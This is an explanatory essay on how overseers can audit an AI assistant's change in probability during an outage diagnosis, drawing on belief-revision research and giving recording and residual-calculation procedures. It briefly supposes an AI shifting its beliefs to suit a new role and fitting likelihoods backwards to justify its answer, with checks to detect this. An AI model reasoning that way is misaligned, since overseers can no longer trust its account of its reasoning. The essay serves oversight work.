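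Piermont also gives a test that uses only the probabilities before and after the change in belief, since nobody may ever have formed the extended probabilities as a separate step. The ratio between the probabilities of two old hypotheses may change only if the evidence excludes part of at least one of them. If the evidence excludes part of one and leaves the other intact, the intact hypothesis cannot become less probable relative to the other.

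The AI could properly get from 0.30 to 0.72 by this route. Suppose the log shows that hardware faults come in two kinds and rules out one of them, while the faulty update remains fully possible. If the excluded kind accounted for five-sixths of the 0.70 the AI had assigned to hardware, about 0.117 is left for hardware against 0.30 for the update, which puts the update at 0.72. The overseer can then check whether about five in six of the company's hardware faults really were of the excluded kind.

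When new evidence rests on a distinction the reasoner had never drawn, and every old hypothesis is partly compatible with that evidence and partly not, extended Bayesianism allows almost any new set of probabilities. It requires only that hypotheses with a probability of zero stay at zero. Piermont accepts this result and calls such a discovery a paradigm shift. Because sufficiently novel evidence can make nearly any change permissible, an overseer needs the AI to give its reasons for the particular change it made.

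### How people respond to unforeseen events

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep the ratios between their old probabilities constant when a new outcome is added. In their first experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. The students did not know these proportions and were paid under a scheme that rewarded honest probability estimates. The experimenters then revealed a second urn with 15 balls of a new value, tipped them into the first, and asked for the probabilities again. The true probabilities of the original prizes fell from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, which keeps the ratio at 2 to 3.

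The students lowered both figures by about the right amount, and the average ratio hardly moved. But individual students varied a lot, and only 68 of the 343 in this comparison kept their ratio exactly constant. In one of the four groups, students knew that new prizes might appear and then saw one worth 375 tokens. Of the 100 students in that group, 61 shifted the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, an imbalance too large to put down to chance.

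In a second experiment, 174 students in Britain drew 30 marbles from each of several virtual urns. After every draw, they gave a probability for each colour they had seen and for "any other colour". Again, the ratios between the old colours did not drift systematically when a new one turned up. But the students' estimates for the possibilities that replaced "any other colour" added up to more than their earlier estimate for "any other colour". Psychologists call this unpacking bias. If language models show the same bias, part of the 0.40 for an attack may come from naming the possibility. According to Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), about a third of the students still expected an unseen colour after the last draw.

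These results support the rule less than they seem to. In the registry entry for a follow-up, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the experimenters point out that reverse Bayesianism's prediction is the same as a null result. The new balls carried no information about the old ones, so students who never reconsidered the old balls would also have passed. The follow-up therefore used urns whose underlying proportions could change.

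Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) report in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* that people do not systematically depart from constant ratios when parts of the old world survive in the new one. When a change of regime is possible, people eventually give up their picture of the old world and adopt a completely different one. This seems reasonable. If an attack is one more thing that could have gone wrong, the incident history still shows how often updates and hardware fail. If the company has moved all its servers to another provider, the history may no longer be a guide to either.

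### A replaced prior

A reasoner can also keep the same hypotheses but decide that it started from the wrong probabilities. Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010) gives a formal account of when this happens. In his example, an investor relies on one economic model in normal times. After a financial crisis that was very improbable under that model, the investor concludes that the model was wrong and looks for another.

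Ortoleva's reasoner has several candidate priors, a "prior over priors" that gives each candidate a weight, and a threshold. Each candidate covers the possible evidence as well as the hypotheses. In the outage, the AI might have one prior for routine operations and another for a period when the release team is under strain:

| | Routine | Strained |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of this prior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
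| Probability of a faulty update | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the log entry after a faulty update | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the log entry after another failure | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Overall probability of the log entry | 0.032 | 0.192 |
| Probability of a faulty update, given the log entry | 0.56 | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the rule works as follows:

1. The AI adopts the prior with the greatest weight, which is the routine one, and answers 0.30.
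2. When the log entry arrives, the AI checks how probable the routine prior had made it. The answer is 0.032.
3. Had this been above the threshold, the AI would have conditioned in the ordinary way and answered 0.56.
4. Because 0.032 is below the threshold, the AI returns to the prior over priors. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the prior gave to the log entry, which yields 0.026 for the routine prior and 0.038 for the strained one.
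5. The AI adopts the strained prior, conditions that on the log entry, and answers 0.72.

A full Bayesian with the same two priors would have averaged them, starting at about 0.33 and finishing at about 0.66. Ortoleva's reasoner uses only the more probable prior until it meets news which that prior made too unlikely, and then uses only the other. He thinks people behave this way, and that it may be sensible because working out the predictions of many models takes a lot of effort, and complicated mixtures of models can fit past data too closely and predict badly. The rule also covers news that had a probability of zero, where conditioning is undefined. If the threshold is zero, the rule departs from conditioning only for such news.

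The log entry has a likelihood ratio of 3 under both priors, so an overseer who looked only at how the AI read the log would find nothing wrong. The overseer could find the difference by asking the AI how likely a faulty update was before anyone saw the log. An AI that has replaced its prior now says 0.46, where it used to say 0.30. Over a longer period, such an AI would update by conditioning after ordinary news, but its beliefs would jump after improbable news.

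Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that the rule can reproduce almost any pattern of belief change if someone chooses the prior over priors afterwards, because the threshold can be as close to 1 as they like. The rule therefore constrains an AI only if somebody wrote down the candidate priors and the threshold before the log arrived. One also has to describe the evidence at a sensible level of detail. The exact text of a log, down to the timestamps, is extremely improbable under any prior, so an AI that tested its assumptions against that text would replace them every time.

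The rule also doesn't justify the change in the original example, where the AI moved from 0.30 to 0.46 when the engineer made it a reviewer. Ortoleva's reasoner replaces its prior because the old one predicted badly, but a new assignment doesn't show that the AI's prior predicted badly about the servers.

### Changed likelihoods

The remaining part of the model is the link between hypotheses and evidence. Two people can agree on the prior and on what the log contains but disagree about which hypotheses it supports. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who offer a new interpretation of known facts without adding any. The paper defines a model as a set of likelihoods, and assumes that the audience keeps its prior and adopts whichever interpretation makes the known data most probable.

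In the paper's main example, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially regards every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If one rate governs all five ventures, the investor should expect the sixth to succeed with a probability of 57%. The entrepreneur replies that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three ventures count, which raises the probability to 80%. The five outcomes had a probability of 1.7% if the rate stayed the same and 8.3% if it changed, so the investor accepts the entrepreneur's story, even though the rate stayed the same in this example.

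Part of the investor's change in belief comes from information and part from the persuader's framing. Before seeing the record, the investor would have given the next venture a 50% chance. The record on its original reading raises this to 57%, and the new reading adds another 23 points, bringing it to 80%. The same division applies to the outage. If the log has a likelihood ratio of 2, the information raises the AI's probability from 0.30 to 0.46. If the AI then reinterprets the log as six times as probable after a faulty update as otherwise, the new reading raises it from 0.46 to 0.72.

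A persuader cannot move people as far as they like, because a reading that fits the data very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising data should not change anyone's mind much. The limit follows from Bayes' rule. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the likelihood of the data under it, divided by the overall probability of the data. No likelihood can exceed 1, so

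overall probability of the data ≤ old probability / new probability

Any reading of the log that takes the AI from 0.30 to 0.72 must therefore give the log an overall probability of at most 0.30/0.72, or about 0.417. The original reading gave it 0.39. For the new reading to give the log a higher probability than that and still take the AI to 0.72, at least 94% of faulty updates would have to leave an entry like this one. The figure in the incident history was 60%, so the overseer has good grounds to reject the new reading.

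Two questions can distinguish an AI that has changed its likelihoods from one that has replaced its prior, at least if the AI answers both candidly. An AI that has changed its likelihoods will still say 0.30 when asked how probable a faulty update was before it saw the log. But it will give a different answer than it did before when asked how often faulty updates, and other failures, produce such an entry.

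Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a naive audience that doesn't adjust for the persuader having chosen an interpretation after seeing the data. An AI can make the same mistake without a persuader if it looks for an interpretation that suits its new role. Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably help, because each has an incentive to offer an interpretation that fits the past data better than the previous one. The audience ends up with an interpretation under which the data were expected, so it learns very little from them.

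### Is model revision irrational?

The main argument against revision, due to David Lewis, is that a bookmaker who knows someone's plan to depart from conditioning can guarantee that they lose money. Weinstein accepts the argument but finds that the guaranteed loss cannot exceed the person's initial probability of ever making such a revision, multiplied by the most they can lose on bets made afterwards. If someone initially sees a 5% chance that they will ever revise, and never risks more than $100 after a revision, the guaranteed loss is at most $5.

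According to the person's initial beliefs, every bet they accept before a revision has an expected value of zero or more. Only the later bets can have a negative expected value, and they apply only 5% of the time, so the expected loss on the whole set is at most 5% of $100. If the person loses at least a certain amount in every possible outcome, that amount cannot be larger than the expected loss.

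Weinstein weighs this small drawback against the harm of never revising. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and updates only by conditioning must still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads after seeing 100 heads in a row. Someone who starts out open to every possible bias would learn from the run of heads, but if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, they would become ever more confident that the tosses are independent and the coin is fair. They could always add the missed pattern to their prior, but nobody can list all such patterns in advance. A prior that covers every computable pattern exists in theory, but no computer can calculate with it.

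The argument makes occasional revision look reasonable, but it depends on revisions being rare overall. If an AI tests its assumptions against 20 independent logs and has a 5% chance of abandoning those assumptions each time, it has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once, and the guaranteed loss could be as high as $64 in every $100. Weinstein's remedy is for the reasoner, on first suspecting a pattern, to specify which later observations would justify a change of model, while those observations are still improbable, and to keep a running total of the risk.

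This result does little to protect a revision that follows from a new role. Whoever assigns the role also controls when the revision happens, so the AI has no reason to regard the revision as rare.

Weinstein's bound also concerns only consistency. A person could revise once in a lifetime, lose almost nothing to a bookmaker, and still have replaced a good model with a bad one. Whether the new model is better depends on how well it predicts data that played no part in choosing it. The investor who believes that this time is different can test that belief against the entrepreneur's next few ventures. An AI that now blames software updates more often can give probabilities for the causes of the next few outages before anyone knows what caused them.

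## What to record before and after a change

You can't tell from the answers 0.30 and 0.72 which likelihoods the AI used to get from one to the other. To classify the change, you need a record of more than the first answer.

### How little the numbers rule out

Recording many more credences before and after a change would not solve the problem. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, considers a large group of people who share one prior and one way of reading signals. Each person receives a signal. An analyst sees everyone's exact credences before and after, but not how the people think the signals relate to the truth. If there are finitely many possibilities and the prior rules none of them out, any pattern of new credences fits Bayes' rule under some model of the signals.

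This holds even for an AI that answers 0.72 whatever log it reads. Molavi's proof adds a signal that the AI thought possible but that never arrives. Suppose the AI gave a probability of 1/3 to getting a log of the kind engineers really send, and 2/3 to some other message that would have lowered its credence to 0.09. On average it expected to end up at 1/3 × 0.72 + 2/3 × 0.09, which is 0.30, exactly its prior. It is a perfectly consistent Bayesian with a strange view of what it was going to read. In general, the construction needs a weight w above zero and no greater than 1 such that

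prior = w × average new credence + (1 − w) × credence after the message that never comes

Any w up to 0.30/0.72, or about 0.417, works here. That is also the highest probability the log can have under a persuader's reading.

In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) notes an exception for quantities with no upper limit, such as the cost of an outage. For these, the new credences cannot have a much fatter tail than the prior. A credence also can't rise from zero. The analyst could rule out much more by assuming that people know how often each signal really arrives, because their average new credence would then have to equal their prior. But that assumes something about their model, which the analyst was trying to discover.

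### What forecasts add

Bohren and Hauser (2024) show in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* that an analyst usually needs both an updating rule and a belief forecast to identify someone's model. The updating rule lists the credence the person adopts after each possible signal. The belief forecast gives the probabilities the person assigned, beforehand, to ending up at each of those credences. Many models usually fit either one alone, but at most one model fits both, apart from differences between signals that lead to the same credence.

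Suppose a log can point to the software update, be ambiguous or point elsewhere, and the AI answers 0.72, 0.30 and 0.09 respectively. One AI with this rule expects the three kinds of log with probabilities of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. Another expects them with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Both forecasts average out to the prior of 0.30. The likelihoods then follow from Bayes' rule:

P(log | faulty update) = forecast probability of that log × credence after it / prior

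If the update was faulty, the probability of a log that points to it is 0.10 × 0.72/0.30, or 0.24, for one AI and 0.72 for the other. If something else was the cause, the same calculation gives 0.04 and 0.12. Both AIs treat such a log as six times as probable after a faulty update, so both raise their probability that the update was at fault from 0.30 to 0.72. But one AI expects such logs three times as often as the other, and the company can check that against its incident history.

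An AI's forecast of its own credences can also show that no single model fits. For one model to fit, the forecast's average must equal the prior, and the forecast must give some probability to the credences the AI actually adopts. If the AI forecasts that such a log would move its credence to 0.46, gives no chance to 0.72, and then answers 0.72, either its model changed in between or it predicted itself badly. Bohren and Hauser distinguish errors in reading evidence from errors in anticipating how one will read it, and find that one kind places little restriction on the other, so an AI might forecast the textbook answer and still overreact when it reads the log.

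An overseer can see only how a person responds to the signal they actually received. An AI is easier to study because the overseer can give different logs to copies of the saved conversation and work out from the responses much of the rule the AI uses to update its beliefs.

### Is every revision conditioning in a larger model?

Someone could object that model revision doesn't exist, because if conditioning in the recorded model does not produce 0.72, conditioning in a larger model might. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) proves a theorem about when this is possible, and *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) restates and extends it. A change counts as conditioning in some larger model if and only if there is a fixed number B such that no possibility has become more than B times as probable. With a finite list of possibilities, this requires only that no probability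 rises from zero.

The move from 0.30 to 0.72 easily meets the theorem's condition, with B = 2.4. We can build the larger model by inventing a claim E that is certain to be true if a faulty update caused the outage and has a probability of 1/6 if it didn't. Conditioning on E multiplies the odds that it did by six. The theorem doesn't limit what E means, so E could be "the log contains this entry", "the engineer wants a culprit" or something no one could express. Huttegger grants that such claims may be "mere mathematical artifacts", and treats the existence of a larger model as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning.

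The objection looks weaker when we consider what the AI would have believed without the new assignment. Huttegger shows that a set of possible changes fits one larger model only if the prior is a weighted average of all the credences that could result. Suppose a defender of the AI says that the new assignment was itself evidence and properly raised the AI's credence from 0.30 to 0.46. Then not getting a new assignment should have lowered that credence below 0.30. If the AI would have stayed at 0.30 without one, the average of the two possible credences is above its prior of 0.30, unless it had given the assignment zero probability. The defender can still defend the claim by positing a message that never came, as in Molavi's proof, but has to explain what that message was and why the AI expected it.

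A change is a model revision only relative to some reference model. The overseer can fix that reference by recording the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods before the log arrives, then judge the change against them. A larger model built afterwards can fit almost anything, so its fit is no evidence that the AI used it. But if the AI had said in advance that a request to review the release team would double the odds of a faulty update, the request would be evidence within the reference model, and the doubling would be an evidence-driven update.

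Judging changes against a sparse reference model will make sensible responses to unforeseen news look like revisions. It helps to keep two reference models, one built from the AI's own answers and one from the company's incident history. Comparing the change with the AI's answers shows whether its assumptions shifted, and comparing it with the incident history shows whether those assumptions were any good.

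### What to write down

Before the log arrives, the overseer should save six things with the date and time:

1. **The hypotheses**, including a catch-all.
2. **The prior** for each hypothesis. The priors should add up to 1.
3. **The likelihoods of foreseeable evidence.** For each hypothesis, how probable is a log that points to the update, or one that points to a failed disk? A handful of broad categories is enough.
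4. **A few conditional probabilities on related questions.** If a faulty update is to blame, how likely is it that rolling it back will restore the service? The log bears mainly on the cause, so this answer should hardly move. The overseer can also ask what the AI would conclude from a request to review the release team.
5. **The exact context**, including any standing instructions from the company, retrieved documents, results from tools and the AI's own earlier answers, in order.
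6. **The AI's version and settings**, such as how much randomness the program uses in choosing words and how long it may reason.

After the change, the overseer asks the questions behind items 1 to 4 again in the same words, saves new copies of items 5 and 6, and notes who selected the log and how.

Asking all these questions in the working conversation would influence the rest of it. A question about attacks introduces the idea of an attack, and an AI that has just stated a likelihood may try to stay consistent with it. It is better to ask each side question in a branch, a copy of the saved conversation with that one question added, and discard the branch afterwards. The main question stays in the working conversation, where the stronger models are usually more coherent.

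A fresh session that contains the facts but none of the AI's answers prevents its earlier answer from influencing the later one. If the AI saw its own 0.30 when it answered the second time, it may have stayed close to that figure, or changed it to appear responsive. Jhang avoided this by asking for the earlier and later probabilities in separate calls to the program. Separate calls make the answers vary more, and a continued conversation can also differ from a fresh estimate for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

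### Ways of asking for a probability

The simplest method is to ask for a number, which works with any AI but gives coarse answers. Jhang cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that language models mostly state their confidence in multiples of five and between 80 and 100%. Rounding matters little in the middle of the scale. If 0.30 stands for anything from 0.275 to 0.325, the move to 0.72 multiplied the odds by between 5.3 and 6.8. But 0.95 could stand for odds anywhere between 12 to 1 and 39 to 1, and an AI that starts at 100% can't raise its number in response to supporting evidence. For important questions near the ends of the scale, an overseer can ask for odds, or for a choice between "1 in 20" and "1 in 100".

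Asking for several weighted estimates moves answers away from the extremes but can also hide part of the response to evidence. Across Jhang's 15 main set-ups, asking the AI for five weighted estimates instead of one changed the measured movement by between −13.7 and +0.5 points. In 14 set-ups, the estimate with the largest weight moved most, followed by the weighted average and then the plain average. The overseer therefore has to record the formula used to combine the estimates as well as the question.

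Someone with technical access can instead ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability that the AI assigns to "yes" as its next word. This avoids round numbers but has other limits. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that each probability applies to a single token (a word or piece of a word), while many answers take several tokens, and that most providers reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Token probabilities also tend to be extreme. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that they are usually much more concentrated than human opinion, though matching a population's opinions is a different task from expressing one's own uncertainty. If the AI reasons before answering, its reasoning trace may already have settled on "yes", and the next-word probability then mostly shows how likely the AI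 is to repeat that conclusion.

A third method is to ask for a verdict many times and count the answers. If the AI blames the update in 30 of 100 runs, the share is 0.30, with a standard error of nearly 5 points. Measuring the share of a rare answer takes far more runs. The share also need not equal the AI's credence. An AI that gives a faulty update a 30% chance and always names the likelier cause will blame something else in all 100 runs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* found something like this with a Llama model. When asked to name one destination at a time for flights from one airport, the model named very few places, but a single request for a full list with probabilities produced a varied distribution.

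No method is the definitive way to find out what the AI "really" believes. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a philosophical study, concludes that the existing techniques may be unreliable even if language models do have credences. For most overseers, the practical choice is to record the confidence the AI states as a number and use another method as a check.

An overseer has to use the same method to get the AI's probabilities before and after a change. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) asked models for probabilities before and after showing them evidence on 4,975 exam-style problems. The later answers roughly followed Bayes' rule with one extra number, α, which multiplies the combined logarithms of the prior and the evidence. An α of 1 gives ordinary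 conditioning, and an α of 0.8 would turn a correct posterior of 0.72 into about 0.68. The estimated α varied with the method of extracting probabilities, among other things. An overseer who switches from stated numbers to token probabilities between the two measurements could therefore mistake the switch for a change in how the AI handles evidence.

### Conditional on the log, or with the log in the context

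*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for choosing informative questions, uses a notation that makes the overseer's problem clearer. In this notation, p(a|b) is a true conditional probability, which comes from one joint distribution over a and b, while p(a;b) is whatever probability the program gives to a when b is in its context. The semicolon means only that b can influence the answer.

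Unlike a Bayesian reasoner, a language model can give inconsistent probabilities when the order of the questions changes. Suppose the AI puts the probability of a faulty update at 0.30 and, in a branch that assumes a faulty update, puts the probability of the log entry at 0.60. The joint probability of the update and the entry is then 0.18. In another branch, the AI gives the entry 0.40 before anyone mentions a cause, then gives the faulty update 0.72 with the entry in its context. The joint probability is now about 0.29, so the two sets of answers cannot come from a single joint distribution.

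In this notation, 0.72 is p(update; log, new assignment). The reference model gives p(update | log), which is 0.46 if the entry also has a probability of 0.30 after other failures. Researchers build coherence scores from gaps like the one between these two values. Asking "what would you say if the log contained this entry?" does not produce a true conditional either, because the supposition only adds text to the context. The overseer has to calculate the conditional from the recorded prior and likelihoods.

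The gap can be large. Choudhury and colleagues had language models play Twenty Questions and found that the models often proposed answers that contradicted what they had already learned, especially later in the game. They then had the model check each candidate against every earlier reply and discard those that failed. With this filter, GPT-4o identified the right animal in 93% of games, compared with 25% when the method relied on the model's unfiltered answers. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so these figures don't show how large the gap is in current systems.

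### The noise floor

Some of any change is noise, and an overseer can measure how much by asking the same question several times in several wordings before the log arrives. The size of the change that noise alone could plausibly produce is the noise floor. Rewording matters because, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* notes, a program's output probabilities can differ between questions that mean the same thing. Suppose four wordings, with three fresh branches each, give these probabilities of a faulty update:

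| Wording | Answers |
|---|---|
| "How likely is it that a faulty update caused the outage?" | 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 |
| "What is the probability that a faulty update was the cause?" | 0.25, 0.30, 0.30 |
| "What are the chances that the outage came from a faulty update?" | 0.35, 0.40, 0.35 |
| "How likely is it that something else was the cause?" (subtracted from 1) | 0.25, 0.20, 0.25 |

The calculation uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

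1. Convert every answer. For example, 0.30 becomes −0.85 and 0.40 becomes −0.41.
2. Measure the spread among repeats of the same wording. The standard deviation, pooled over the four wordings, is about 0.14.
3. Add the variation between wordings. The standard deviation of a single answer to a randomly chosen wording is about 0.30.
4. Multiply by √2, because a change is the difference between two noisy answers. This gives 0.20 for the same wording and 0.42 for different wordings.
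5. Double the result for a customary margin of two standard deviations, and convert it back into a factor on the odds.

The noise floor is a factor of about 1.5 if the engineer used the same wording both times and about 2.3 if the wording changed. If the log records a likelihood ratio of 2, the unexplained part of the move to 0.72 is a factor of 3, which is above both floors. A move from 0.30 to 0.40 multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which is barely above the floor for identical wording and below the floor for changed wording.

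Twelve answers give only a rough estimate of the noise, and results from four wordings are weak evidence of how the model would answer a fifth. The noise may also change once a long log is in the context, so it is worth asking the same questions again afterwards, with the same wordings. Comparing the before and after answers for each wording removes any constant effect of phrasing. Repeating a single wording is not enough, because some models give the same number every time, which makes the noise look like zero even if a small change of wording would shift the answer by ten points. The rewordings must also carry the same information, since a phrase such as "the release team's update" may hint that the engineer knows something.

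### When nobody kept a record

If the full conversation survives and the provider still offers the same version of the AI, the overseer can recreate most of the missing record. They cut the saved conversation off just before the log, ask for the priors and likelihoods in separate branches from that point, and check that the AI's answer to the original question is still near 0.30. If it isn't, something has changed, perhaps a hidden instruction or a setting, and the reconstruction is doubtful.

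Asking the AI in the original conversation what it had assumed is much less useful. By then its context contains the log, the new assignment and the answer of 0.72, and Molavi's result guarantees that some likelihoods would justify that answer. If the AI gives such likelihoods, it may only have chosen them afterward to fit the answer.

Without a rerun, the overseer can take the probability the AI gives after seeing the log and calculate the prior it would have needed. *Can You change Your Bayesian prior? (2015)*, a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who calls this "downdating" and sees no reason to think it worse than calculating in the usual direction. If the incident history gives the log a likelihood ratio of 2, an answer of 0.72 means odds of 18/7 after the log and 9/7 before it, so the AI would have needed a prior of about 0.56. The company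 can then check whether faulty updates cause about 56% of its outages. The incident history is older than the conversation, so nobody chose it to fit the answer. This check can show whether 0.72 was a reasonable conclusion, but not whether the AI reached it by conditioning.

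## Comparing one change with what conditioning predicts

Once the overseer has the AI's prior and likelihoods on record, they can calculate the predicted posterior with a few lines of arithmetic. This is the answer the AI should give if it only conditions on the log. The residual is the difference, in log odds, between the predicted posterior and the AI's actual answer. It is the part of the change that conditioning on the recorded model doesn't predict.

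### The calculation

Suppose the AI started at 0.30 and estimated, before it saw the log, that an entry like this appears after 60% of faulty updates and 30% of other failures.

1. Convert the prior to log odds: ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85.
2. Take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio: ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69.
3. Add the two. The sum is −0.15, which is a probability of 0.46. This is the predicted posterior.
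4. Convert the AI's actual answer: ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94.
5. Subtract the prediction from the answer. The residual is 1.10, or ln 3.
6. Compare the residual with the noise floor.

The logged evidence accounts for ln 2 of the total ln 6 change in log odds, or about 39%, and the other 61% is residual. Measuring in percentage points gives nearly the same split here, but only by coincidence. If an AI moves from 0.90 to 0.98 on logged evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, that evidence accounts for 59% of the change in percentage points but only 41% of the change in log odds.

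A negative residual means the AI moved less than its own figures imply. An answer of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log odds, so the residual is infinite too. *From Prompts to Posteriors* avoids this by replacing every zero with one in a million, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement value. It is better for an overseer to ask the AI for odds, or to treat the claim of certainty as a separate problem.

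The 30% for "other failures" is an average over several causes. Suppose the AI gives a disk fault a prior of 0.50 and a network fault 0.20, and expects the entry after 20% of disk faults and 55% of network faults, which average to 30% when weighted by the priors. If the AI then has good reason to rule out a network fault, the figure for other failures drops to 20% and the likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 3, although the AI hasn't changed how often it expects the entry after any single cause. Comparing the causes in pairs avoids this problem, and the overseer doesn't have to list every possible cause.

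### Noise in the prediction

The earlier noise floor covers only the AI's two answers about the cause of the outage. The prediction is also noisy, because the AI's likelihoods vary when it is asked again. If both likelihoods vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, they add a standard deviation of about 0.19 in log units to the prediction. Combining this with the earlier 0.20 for identical wording gives the residual a standard deviation of 0.27. Doubling that raises the floor from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 1.7. With changed wording, the floor is a factor of about 2.5. The residual in the outage example is a factor of 3, which is above both floors.

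Small likelihoods need more care. An error of 0.05 hardly matters when the likelihood is 0.60, but it could change the likelihood ratio by half or more when the likelihood is 0.10.

The noise also depends on where the answer falls on the probability scale. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had models judge the same event repeatedly and found that the variance of the answers was highest for middling probabilities and fell toward either extreme, as it does in people. In log odds, the pattern can reverse. If the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), the spread in log odds is about twice as large at 0.95 as at 0.30, so an overseer can't apply a noise floor measured at one part of the scale to another.

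A floor measured on one AI can't be used for another either. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to language models, choosing questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had further trained on a narrow task typically did so often. A company that has trained its own outage assistant on a narrow task should expect a higher floor and measure it.

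Taking the prior and the likelihoods from separate branches can also introduce error. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three rules: two descriptions of one event should get the same probability, a narrower event shouldn't be more probable than a broader one, and probabilities that must add up to 1 should do so. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half the cases. Within one dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 3 of 30 cases and Gemma-4-31B in 1. Branches share most of their text, so their answers should conflict less than those from unrelated chats. Asking for the prior and both likelihoods together in one extra branch would still be a useful check on whether the predicted posterior stays near 0.46.

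### Finding where the assumptions changed

The overseer asks the AI for its prior and likelihoods again. Suppose the AI still says that it would have put a faulty update at 0.30 before seeing the log, and that 60% of faulty updates leave such an entry, but it now says that only 10% of other failures do. The likelihood ratio is then 6 and the predicted posterior is 0.72, which leaves no residual. The AI has revised its estimate of how often other failures leave such an entry.

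Often the new prior and likelihood ratio explain only part of the change. If the AI now gives a prior of 0.40 and a likelihood ratio of 3, the new prior contributes a factor of about 1.56 and the new ratio a factor of 1.5. Together they explain a factor of 2.33 out of 3. The remaining factor of 1.29 is below the noise floor.

A changed likelihood may have an innocent explanation. Before the log arrived, the AI could only estimate how often a broad category of entry appears, such as "an error from the updated component". The actual entry may name a function that the update introduced, which a failed disk would seldom produce. The overseer can check this by showing the exact entry to a copy of the AI that never received the new assignment and asking it for the likelihoods. If the copy also gives 0.6 and 0.1, the recorded category was too broad and the log was stronger evidence than the earlier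 estimates implied.

A worse possibility is that the AI worked backwards from 0.72, since some likelihoods will always justify the answer. Several checks can help to rule this out:

- **Change the answer in the context.** Make two copies of the conversation, one with the AI's answer of 0.72 and one edited to show 0.46, and ask each copy for the likelihoods. If the first gives a ratio of 6 and the second a ratio of 2, the AI is fitting its likelihoods to whatever answer it finds.
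- **Remove the log.** Keep the new assignment, delete the log and the answer, and ask how often other faults would leave such an entry. If the AI already says 10%, it didn't invent the figure to defend 0.72, but the figure came with the assignment and not with the evidence.
- **Count past cases.** Suppose the company has records of 40 outages with other causes, and 12 of them left such an entry. If the true rate were 10%, a count of 12 or more would happen less than once in 2,000 such sets of records.
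- **Ask how well the new assumptions fit.** Under the old likelihoods the entry had an overall probability of 0.39. Under the new ones it has 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.25. The entry is therefore a reason to prefer the old assumptions, and the AI needs some other ground for the new ones.

If the AI passes the first check but fails the third, it sincerely holds the new assumption and is wrong about it.

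### How well language models condition

This comparison takes for granted that an AI with unchanged assumptions would have answered about 0.46. That depends on how well the AI conditions on evidence, which researchers have tested with much the same calculation.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical records. They showed each model some of a patient's measurements and took its probability of diabetes as the prior. They then asked how likely the remaining measurements would be with and without diabetes, revealed those measurements, and compared the model's new probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives. The typical gap between the two ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama to about 50 for Gemini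 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the new probability predicted the diagnosis worse than both the prior and the probability calculated with Bayes' rule.

These figures probably understate what the same models could do, because the prompt told them to answer with only a single letter. The researchers read the probabilities from the model's choice between the two letters, a method that tends to give extreme values.

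*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, by Imran and colleagues, measured conditioning over thousands of small changes. In one of their examples, the text of a conversation about literature leads up to the speaker's favourite author, who could be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". For each such pair of possibilities c₁ and c₂ and each piece of evidence x, they calculated

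expected change = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed change = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The residual is the observed change minus the expected change. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected changes over 6,460 combinations. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for both Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

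A correlation can be high even if every change is too small. An AI that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. For judging one change, the slope of observed against expected changes is more useful, and it was below 0.5 for all the models in the paper's summary of results. With a slope of 0.48, an AI that started at 0.30 would move to only 0.37 after reading a log with a likelihood ratio of 2. The researchers couldn't explain the low slopes. Errors in the measured likelihoods may be part of the reason, since they flatten a slope of this kind. About a quarter of the changes went in the wrong direction. The models were small and had received only their initial training on text, so the figures are a poor guide to a current assistant.

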